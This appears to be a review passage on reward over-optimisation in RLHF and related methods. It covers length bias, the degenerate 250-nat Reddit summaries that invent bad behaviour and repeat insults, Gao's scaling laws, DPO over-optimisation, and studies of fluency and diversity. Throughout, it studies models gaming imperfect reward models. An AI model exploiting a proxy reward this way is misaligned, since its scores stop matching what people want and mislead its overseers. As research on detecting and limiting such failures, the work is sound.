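To estimate how much length contributed, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It used which models wrote the two summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths, to predict which summary a labeller would choose. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the larger RLHF model's win rate against the references from about 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, the scale the regression uses, the fall is from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's advantage over the references. It accounts for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models.

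Most of the gain therefore remains after the correction. *DecipherPref* (2023), which reanalysed OpenAI's human judgements, found that the preference for longer summaries was less obvious on Reddit than on news. This is consistent with the original agreement figures, in which choosing the longer summary matched a labeller's choice 54% to 57% of the time on Reddit and 62% on news.

The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. When labellers edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version about three quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the two rates were almost equal, at about 89%. Training a model on this reward would somewhat encourage it to write longer summaries than people wanted, although the cap on length limited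 this effect.

Correcting for length is much less reliable on news articles, which the researchers used to test whether the Reddit training transferred. The larger RLHF model's summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25 for quality, while the human references averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54. OpenAI reported that the model scored higher than the references after controlling for length. But the standard deviation of the model's summary lengths was only 30 characters, so correcting to 314 characters means extrapolating more than four standard deviations beyond the model's average.

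### Pushing the reward too far

All these gains came from models trained with β = 0.05. The researchers tested how far optimisation could go by training several models with different values of β against an earlier reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and about three quarters as much training data. Labellers compared each model's summaries with the references.

With this reward model, halving the penalty β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from the SFT model fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. At β = 0.07, the divergence was 9.4 nats.

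Labellers' preference for the summaries rose at first as the models moved away from the SFT model, then levelled off and fell, eventually to below where it had started. The reward model predicted further improvement throughout, and in the later part of the curve its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

OpenAI reported that the summaries people liked best had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human references, which hints at where the reward model stopped being reliable. A plausible explanation is that the reward model was trained on text of that quality and could score it accurately, but had almost no examples that deserved a higher score. Beyond that point, the summarisation model could increase its reward only by producing text that the reward model overrated.

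The curve comes from one reward model and a handful of training runs, so the position of its peak is not a general rule. Studies since 2022 have fitted equations to curves of this kind. KL divergence also measures different things for different methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality when their average rewards were equal, but PPO had moved further from the SFT model. For best-of-N, the divergence is approximately

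log N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing the best of 512 summaries gives a divergence of 5.2 nats. Reaching the 19 nats of the β = 0.05 run this way would take nearly 500 million summaries per post. Some of PPO's divergence must therefore come from changes to the text that do not increase the reward.

### Summaries at 250 nats

The researchers printed eight summaries from a model that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Its KL penalty must have been far weaker than in the main runs. At their β of 0.05, the penalty for 250 nats would be 12.5 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary with a lead of that size would win about 270,000 comparisons for every one it lost.

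The eight posts deal with unrelated problems, including a broken fridge, an unpaid share of rent, old scars and a wish to take up gymnastics, but nearly all the summaries follow one pattern. Somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable offer of compromise, and three question marks follow. This is "negatively effecting" some part of life. The writer then insults the behaviour and begs for help.

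| Feature | Summaries with it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| "dumbass" | 8 |
| "pls" | 8 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| "compromise" | 6 |
| "halp" | 5 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

The misspellings recur as regularly as the phrases. The text is clearly less fluent, and it is also less varied across inputs, since the model describes a landlord and a girlfriend in almost the same words. No one calculated a diversity score for these samples, but the repetition is too strong to be chance.

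Stiennon and colleagues observed that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, for example that the landlord is slow to repair the fridge or that the roommate is keeping rent money. This model still used the post to fill in its pattern, unlike GPT-2 without a penalty, which had written the same string after every passage.

The over-optimised summaries sometimes capture only a very rough gist of the post. In the gymnastics post, a 28-year-old man asks whether it is too late to start. The summary says that he is stubbornly putting it off for logistical reasons and that this is harming his academic progress, but none of that is in the post. In another case, the reference summary describes a girlfriend who hides what she does online, while the over-optimised summary says she was snooping. These summaries follow a pattern in which someone behaves badly, and the model invents the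 bad behaviour to fit it.

Tests of the project's reward models suggest where some of the stock phrases came from. The researchers took reference summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories where people aren't looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where requests for advice are common, and the labelling instructions required a good summary to serve the same purpose as the post, so a request for advice was usually a sign of a good summary. A small reward model could learn to reward the request itself, and a summarisation model strongly optimised for that reward would then ask for advice in every summary.

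The origin of the insults is less certain. The researchers had removed the more profane reference summaries before supervised training, so the SFT models that wrote most of the summaries for comparison probably swore very little. The reward model's training data would then have contained few examples showing that people dislike swearing.

The reward models were also weak at detecting incoherence. When the researchers shuffled the first three sentences of a post, the smaller model scored the original order higher only 68% of the time, and the larger one 76%. Both were much better at detecting when a summary had swapped the people in the story, scoring the correct version higher 93% and 97% of the time. A reward that responds strongly to who did what but only weakly to coherence would produce summaries much like those of the 250-nat model, which told a recognisable story in poor English.

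### Automatic scores after tuning

Since hiring people to rate summaries is slow and expensive, researchers often use automatic scores instead. The standard one for summarisation was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human reference. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE and the log-probability of a summary under their SFT models, along with simpler measures such as length. They sampled pairs of summaries from one model at a temperature of 0.7 and checked how often each score matched a labeller's preference.

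| Agreement with a labeller | Pairs from SFT, 1.3B | Pairs from SFT, 6.7B | Pairs from RLHF, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Log-probability under SFT, 6.7B | 62% | 54% | 47% |
| Longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences only weakly for SFT summaries, and no better than chance after RLHF. Log-probability also dropped to about chance, agreeing with labellers 47% of the time, with a standard error of about 2 points. Part of the drop reflects harder comparisons, because labellers agreed with each other less often on the RLHF pairs. But the reward model still did better than chance on those pairs, so a score could still detect some differences in quality.

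One reviewer had suggested that training on ROUGE directly might have worked just as well, since the RLHF models had good ROUGE scores as well as good ratings. In the published paper, the researchers tested a version of this idea by sampling up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller SFT model and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than when they selected with a reward model. This is hardly surprising, since the summary with the best possible ROUGE score is the reference itself, and labellers already preferred the RLHF models' summaries to the references.

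The log-probability result matters more for measuring fluency, because perplexity is calculated from log-probability. If readers are no more likely to prefer text to which an SFT model assigns a higher probability, lower perplexity is poor evidence that tuned text is better. The KL penalty had already favoured text with a high probability under the SFT model, so the remaining differences in probability had little to do with quality.

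There are two reasons not to dismiss perplexity altogether. First, the log-probabilities appear to be totals for the whole summary, because the longer summary in a pair had the higher log-probability only 26% to 30% of the time. Perplexity is averaged per token, so it lacks this bias towards short text and might have agreed with labellers somewhat more often. Second, the labellers were choosing the better summary rather than the more fluent one. When both summaries are clear, that choice depends mostly on coverage, so even a perfect measure of fluency would predict it little better than chance.

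Perplexity under the SFT model would certainly have detected the failure at 250 nats. The KL divergence is the average of log π − log π_SFT over the tuned model's outputs. Because log π can't be above zero, the average log-probability under the SFT model must be −250 or lower. For 48-token summaries, that is at most −5.2 per token, or a perplexity of at least 180. For the main 6.7-billion-parameter model, at 14 nats, the same calculation gives a minimum perplexity of only 1.3, which is too low to be informative. Perplexity under the SFT model can therefore identify badly degraded text, but it is of little use for ranking readable summaries.

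### Ratings at temperature 0

The researchers found that low temperatures gave the best summaries, so they set the temperature to 0 for every model in the final human ratings. Per-input diversity was therefore zero both before and after training. Labellers also judged each summary by itself, so they had no reason to mark down a phrase that appeared in hundreds of others. Summaries could have become less varied as the figure rose from 43% to 61% without affecting either number.

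Two other results hint that RLHF did reduce variety. The RLHF models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models at temperature 0, but higher scores at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature harms a model's summaries less if the model has concentrated its probability on a few good ones. Agreement between labellers also fell from 71% to 60%, possibly because the summaries they compared were more alike and so harder to choose between. But the 60% figure has a standard error of about 6 points, and labellers would also find it hard to choose between summaries that were quite different but equally good.

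## Studies since 2022 of how far a reward can be pushed

The misspelt summaries at 250 nats came from a small set of runs, because every point on the curve needed new human ratings. Since 2022 researchers have drawn the same curve in far more detail with ratings from another model. Their results show clearly how a score rises and falls as optimisation pressure grows, but they are weaker evidence on whether the text itself still breaks down, as it did in 2019 and 2020.

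### A formula for over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The main runs used PPO with no KL penalty.

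Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model. Under RL, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

and under best-of-N it followed R(d) = d(α − βd). The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.

The RL curve peaks where its derivative, α − β ln d − β, is zero, which is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The score falls back to its starting level when ln d = α/β. For example, if α/β is 3, the score peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and returns to its starting level at about 403 nats.

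| α/β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | KL divergence where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 148 |
| 3 | 55 | 403 |
| 3.5 | 148 | 1,097 |

A small change in the ratio moves the peak a long way, so no single KL divergence is safe for every reward model. Larger proxies had almost the same α but a lower β, which moves the peak further out. More training data for the proxy also raised the gold score, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, and a 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

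Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the run earlier. Stopping early also keeps a model near its starting point, so this result need not conflict with the GPT-2 runs of 2019, in which removing the penalty led to gibberish. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could depend on their training settings. They also compared only scores, so text written with and without a penalty might differ in fluency at the same KL divergence.

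The formula describes a score, not fluency, and a falling gold score could reflect wrong answers, padding or bad grammar. In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy was used to choose among answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a readable sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. The least coherent answer, a ramble about mussels and clams, was the one drawn with no selection.

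Best-of-N can only pick from what the SFT model writes, so it probably would not produce the gibberish that PPO can. The gold model may also overrate strongly optimised text because, as Gao and colleagues noted, reward models may share errors. Nonsense that gets a high score from the proxy could then get one from the gold model too, and people would notice the decline before the gold scores fell.

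### Newer tests of the curve

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Their theory assumes that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K nats can then raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and no one can identify from the data anything better than the best of those, which lies about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average. The gain therefore grows with the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. For 300,000 comparisons, ln 2M is 13.3, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 0.7.

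A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold scores. The law suggests that a modest increase in preference data justifies very little extra optimisation. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-N and by reweighting answers, which both keep to text that the starting model could already write. The exact figures do not carry over to PPO, where some of the divergence comes from changes that earn no reward.

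A reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how far a language model can be trained against it before the results get worse. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in a preference dataset, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each with PPO and no KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different amounts of over-optimisation. Like Gao and colleagues, they judged the outcome by a reward model's score.

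Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They approximated the gain in human-rated quality as A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence and A and B are estimated from a small set of items with several ratings each. When B is negative, this has the same form as Gao's best-of-N formula. However, they made no forecast for strong optimisation and tested the approximation only up to 0.10 nats, whereas a peak at 55 nats would be at 550 times that divergence.

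Papers on new training algorithms have also mostly reported scores. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted reward against KL divergence for Reddit summaries and dialogue. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for dialogue and added a model judge. Compared with the starting model's replies, the judge preferred those from standard PPO 81% of the time and those from the paper's best PPO variant 90% of the time. Such figures show that the replies improved overall, but they do not separate fluency from helpfulness.

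### Over-optimisation with DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They used the Reddit data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and trained Pythia models, which are open base models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β.

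They also compared three loss functions. DPO's logistic loss always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected outputs. IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap, and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with human-written ones.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint did best after a quarter of the data, about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as they moved further from the SFT model. The win rates peaked at different KL divergences, which Rafailov and colleagues show only in graphs. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its SFT model than the larger ones did, and it began to decline almost at once. The largest model hardly declined when trained with IPO.

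Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the RL formula, and Gao's best-of-N formula has that quadratic form. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not establish the logarithmic term in the RL formula.

The decline needs its own explanation, since DPO does not score new text during training. In a small example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible outputs. One person prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has judged y₃, which could be an excellent summary or gibberish. The loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same factor. If all three outputs were equally likely at the start, the loss is therefore the same whether y₁ and y₂ have half the probability each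 or y₃ has almost all of it and the other two split the rest equally.

In a toy experiment with a small neural network and a single preference pair, all three losses moved much of the probability to sequences outside the data. This shift is not always harmful. On the Reddit task, the win rate at first improved while the preferred summaries in the dataset became less probable.

Length explains only part of the over-optimisation. The smallest model's learned preferences correlated with summary length much more strongly than the larger models' did. But when the researchers added a length correction to the training objective, over-optimisation continued and may have worsened.

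The paper includes no sample summaries and doesn't measure fluency, so readers can't tell whether the summaries with the lowest win rates were long-winded, inaccurate or as garbled as the ones from 2020.

### Fluency judged by native speakers

The best recent evidence on fluency comes from Norwegian, which has about 5 million speakers and few human-written examples for training chat models. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started from a base model trained extensively on Norwegian text and gave it brief SFT on 1,000 English conversations. They then used RL with Norwegian prompts and a KL penalty weight of 0.01. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, the language model Mistral Nemo scored each answer out of 10, and training made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

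Mistral Nemo writes poor Norwegian, so the experiment tested whether a disfluent judge would make a fluent model less fluent. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of answers for fluency and were told to ignore accuracy, completeness and length. The win rates below count a tie as half a win. The last column comes from an automatic fluency scorer.

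| Model | Against RL | Against translated SFT | Against Mistral Nemo | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | – | 67.5% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Translated SFT | 32.5% | – | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – | 65.3% |

The RL model was clearly more fluent than its judge. Its lead over the SFT model was smaller, and the annotators found about a third of those pairs equally fluent. The SFT answers were less fluent mostly because they occasionally used phrases that read like literal translations from English.

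To track fluency during training, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic scorer from corrected essays by language learners and from sentences translated into English and back. It agreed with the annotators' consensus 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual annotators did. In a run with a stronger judge, the fluency score rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 steps and then stayed there. The starting model sometimes answered in English, which lowered its score. The early rise came from RL correcting this, not from better grammar.

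The choice of judge made almost no difference to the trained models' fluency. The eight judges had fluency scores from 39% to 84%, but every trained model scored between 92% and 94%. Samuel and colleagues attributed this to on-policy training, in which the model learns only from its own answers. If those answers are fluent, training has no disfluent text to reinforce.

On-policy training alone is not enough to keep text fluent, because GPT-2 also learned from its own samples in 2019 and still collapsed into gibberish without a penalty. The Norwegian runs kept a penalty, and their judge had instructions to consider whether an answer was easy to read and free of repetition. Badly broken text would therefore probably have scored low, even though native-sounding Norwegian was not a criterion.

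The annotators rated only finished models and did not compare the RL model with the one it started from. The evidence that fluency held steady comes from the scorer, and it is measured against training steps instead of KL divergence. The experiment shows that preference fine-tuning can leave fluency intact, but it did not test when fluency fails.

### Broken text in recent experiments

Recent reports describe three kinds of failure: broken text, fluent text of lower quality, and fluent text with less variety. Broken text seems to be the least common. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concluded from earlier work that models mostly exploit superficial features of readable language.

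Broken text still appeared in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), where models trained to write stories using their own verdicts sometimes inserted stray symbols into otherwise normal sentences. In one story, a sentence about a journalist who "had covered small-town oddities for" continues with a string of punctuation marks instead of a length of time.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more severe case. The researchers trained one model to write preambles, short texts that steer a second model towards answers an AI judge will score highly. Nobody needed to read the preambles, so the researchers used a weak KL penalty. With Llama models, the preambles quickly became disfluent while the reward kept rising, but with Command R models and the same settings, they stayed fluent. A penalty that keeps one family of models fluent may therefore be too weak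 for another. Random strings did not raise the judge's scores, so something specific in the disfluent preambles must have raised them.

Perplexity should be good at detecting this kind of failure. In *ContextBench* (2025), five people rated the fluency of 80 texts that ranged from completely unnatural to perfectly natural. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the texts' negative cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity with its sign reversed. This supports the earlier calculation that perplexity would have flagged the 250-nat summaries. Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues plotted scores and win rates against KL divergence, but not perplexity under an independent model, which would be easy to add.

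### Fluent but worse

Padding is the usual example of text that stays fluent as it gets worse. Gao and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. The over-optimised dialogue replies in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) are in ordinary English, but the researchers labelled them too wordy or too cautious.

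The strength of the judge seems to matter a great deal. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write the next turn in a conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. The trained models wrote implausibly long turns, asked needless questions, repeated earlier turns word for word and were excessively polite. A reward based on length stopped some of this but led to other tricks. All these tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training.

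The timing can resemble Gao's curve. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned part of its reward for writing critiques similar to those people wrote. Late in training, it repeated the same critiques at great length, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

Reward training can also reduce repetition. The effect depends on the design of the reward as well as the amount of optimisation. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, one training method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. Another, which compared outputs in pairs and introduced training material in a planned order, lowered the score to 7.5.

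### Fluent but narrow

Low diversity is hard to notice in a single reply. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o to check batches of replies from preference-trained models for odd tokens and repeated patterns. Llama models rarely produced odd tokens, but they often opened with "Certainly" and closed with an offer of more information. Nearly all replies from the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) opened with "Unfortunately", continued with a phrase such as "I must inform you", and then changed direction with "However".

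Many of these replies were truthful. What they lack is across-input diversity, like the 250-nat summaries of 2020.

### What each failure costs in KL divergence

A rough calculation suggests why these failures appear under different amounts of pressure. If the starting model does something with probability p, and tuning makes it always do so but changes nothing else, the tuned model's KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p). The probabilities in the table are invented, except the one in the last row, which is the earlier estimate for GPT-2's gibberish.

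| Change to the text | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always adding a paragraph where the starting model did so half the time | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Always using an opening that began 5% of replies | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Always inserting one symbol with a probability of 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.46 |
| Always writing the same 24 tokens of gibberish | 221 | 11 |

The starting model already used padding and stock phrases, so the penalty for departing from that model barely discourages them, and a slight bias in the reward model is enough to make them universal. A stray symbol requires a larger error in the reward, and complete gibberish requires either an enormous error or a very weak penalty.

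On this reasoning, an ordinary KL penalty preserves fluency much better than concision or variety, so text should become padded and formulaic well before it becomes unreadable. The recent cases fit that order, but they come from different models, rewards and tasks. No published study appears to have followed a single training run to high KL divergence while people rated the fluency, overall quality and variety of its outputs.

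## Dialogue: human ratings, perplexity and variety of replies

Preference fine-tuning can reduce variety more in dialogue than in summarization, because a conversation can continue in many good ways while a summary has to match its post. The best-known results on chat assistants are win rates from human comparisons.

### What raters compared

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method used for Reddit summaries to general requests. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and ranked outputs for a reward model. OpenAI then used PPO to tune GPT-3 against that reward model. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Only 8.4% of the prompts used for the reward model were chat, while 45.6% asked for a piece of writing such as a short story, so the experiment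 only partly covers conversation.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure dropped to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which roughly halves InstructGPT's lead in log-odds, from 1.73 to 0.90. The examples presumably made the task clearer and did little for GPT-3's grammar, so a large part of the original lead had little to do with how well either model wrote. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time, and this comparison is the best guide to the effect of the preference stage.

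Ouyang and colleagues also reported how often outputs were appropriate, obeyed explicit constraints or contained invented facts. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Their main findings don't include separate scores for fluency or coherence, so they don't show whether either improved.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and choose between two possible replies at each turn. Crowdworkers asking for help picked the more helpful and honest reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one so that the researchers knew what to train against. Anthropic deliberately let the crowdworkers decide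 what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Elo is a rescaled Bradley–Terry model in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. They also hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. Bai and colleagues warned that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks. In all the human evaluations they list, people gave overall preferences and did not rate fluency or coherence.

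They did check whether training was exploiting the reward model. They split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned language models against one while scoring them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. This gap is an early sign of over-optimisation, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the replies.

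### Separate ratings for fluency and diversity

Two years earlier, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, asked people to rate fluency and diversity separately. They put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected 45,179 usable exchanges with the public. They then trained new bots on this fixed set of conversations, without letting the bots talk to anyone during training. Most of the rewards came from signs of enjoyment in the conversation, such as laughter or positive sentiment. The method is closely related to preference fine-tuning, but differs in that nobody compared two outputs.

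For the final test, 80 crowdworkers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on five scales. Each average in the table comes from 40 ratings, and most have a 95% margin of error between 0.3 and 0.5.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no RL | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 |
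| RL, no KL penalty | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 |
| Same, with cautious reward estimates | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 |
| RL restricted to likely words | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 |
| RL with KL penalty, first version | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 |
| RL with KL penalty, second version | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 |

Every RL bot scored below the starting model on every scale. The better of the two bots with a KL penalty scored 0.42 points lower for quality, which is within the margins of error. Its drops of 0.95 for fluency and 1.40 for diversity were larger than those margins.

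The penalty helped variety far more than fluency. Without it, the bot, which was rewarded for asking questions, produced almost nothing but questions, including "where did you say to me?". Adding the penalty raised diversity from 1.15 to 2.65 but fluency only from 2.85 to 2.88. This is unexpected because the GPT-2 runs produced English with the penalty and gibberish without it. The fluency scores may not be very reliable, though. According to the paper's text, the cautious reward estimates modestly improved fluency, but in its table fluency falls from 2.85 to 2.15.

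In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained eight bots on one reward each, all with a KL penalty. Fluency held up better this time, with scores from 3.20 to 3.78, close to the starting model's 3.83. Diversity ranged from 1.88 to 3.05, far below the starting model's 4.05. One bot was trained on users' up and down votes on individual replies, the reward closest to preference fine-tuning. Its fluency score of 3.43 was within the margins of error of the starting model's, but its diversity score of 2.88 was lower by well more than the margins of error. Even the bot trained to avoid repeating itself scored only 2.95 for diversity.

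The researchers suspected that the small dataset was the cause, because the bots could settle on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in it. The bots were also weak by later standards, with the starting model averaging 2.65 out of 7 for quality. A user who has one conversation with a bot can notice repeated phrases but cannot see how its replies to the same message would vary, so the diversity ratings measure repetition within a conversation and not per-input diversity.

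### Win rates, length and repeated words

Later work on dialogue relied more on automatic measures. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested several training methods on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data to see whether simpler algorithms could replace PPO. PPO treats every token as a separate decision and needs an extra network to predict rewards.

REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, treats the whole reply as one decision. It raises or lowers the probability of a reply y according to how far the reward R(x,y) lies above or below a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples k replies to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

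Advantage of reply i = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ.

If two replies earn rewards of 3 and 1, their advantages are +2 and −2, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. RAFT also samples k replies but fine-tunes the model only on the best one. Vanilla policy gradient is between REINFORCE and PPO. Like PPO, it works token by token, but it drops most of PPO's safeguards.

GPT-4 compared the models' outputs for 1,000 test prompts with reference texts. For summaries, these were the reference summaries. For dialogue, they were the replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred, which were usually written by another language model. The three win rates below are for Pythia on summaries, Pythia on dialogue and Llama on dialogue. The remaining columns describe only the Llama dialogue models. Diversity-1 is the share of single words that are distinct, and Diversity-2 is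 the share of word pairs that are distinct.

| Method | Summaries, win rate | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Diversity-1 | Diversity-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 | 30.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 | 29.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
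| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 | 28.9 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 | 39.0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 | 33.8 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The choice of method mattered much more for dialogue than for summaries. Llama trained with PPO wrote replies of about 16 tokens and lost two thirds of its comparisons, while Llama trained with DPO wrote replies more than six times as long and won 62%. Training with RLOO led to slightly more wins than DPO with replies a little over half as long, so length alone did not decide the outcome.

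Reply length seems to explain the diversity scores. Neither score rises as average reply length increases, and both are ratios with no correction for length. Multiplying Diversity-1 by average length gives a rough count of distinct words for each reply in the test set. By this measure, DPO has the widest vocabulary, at 8.4, despite having the lowest diversity score. PPO has the narrowest, at 5.6, and the other six models lie between 5.9 and 6.5. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that RLOO and REINFORCE maintain diversity, but they gave no scores for the SFT model, so there is no measure of diversity before preference fine-tuning.

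Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, measured every stage. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama for question answering and instruction following, two tasks close to single-turn dialogue. They reported that RLHF made outputs longer, more repetitive and less varied in both syntax and meaning.

| Measure | Base model | SFT | RLHF |
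|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on instructions, against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1% | 9.4% | 20.6% |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Average similarity in meaning | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Their figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The share of distinct n-grams fell at both stages, but it measures wording more than syntax, and the researchers did not correct it for length, even though SFT roughly tripled the average sentence length and RLHF increased it further. The RLHF outputs were slightly less similar in meaning than the SFT outputs, so any loss of diversity in meaning came with SFT, and RLHF partly reversed it. All three similarities are close to zero, as expected for answers to unrelated prompts, so they probably reflect across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no clear difference in diversity on instruction following.

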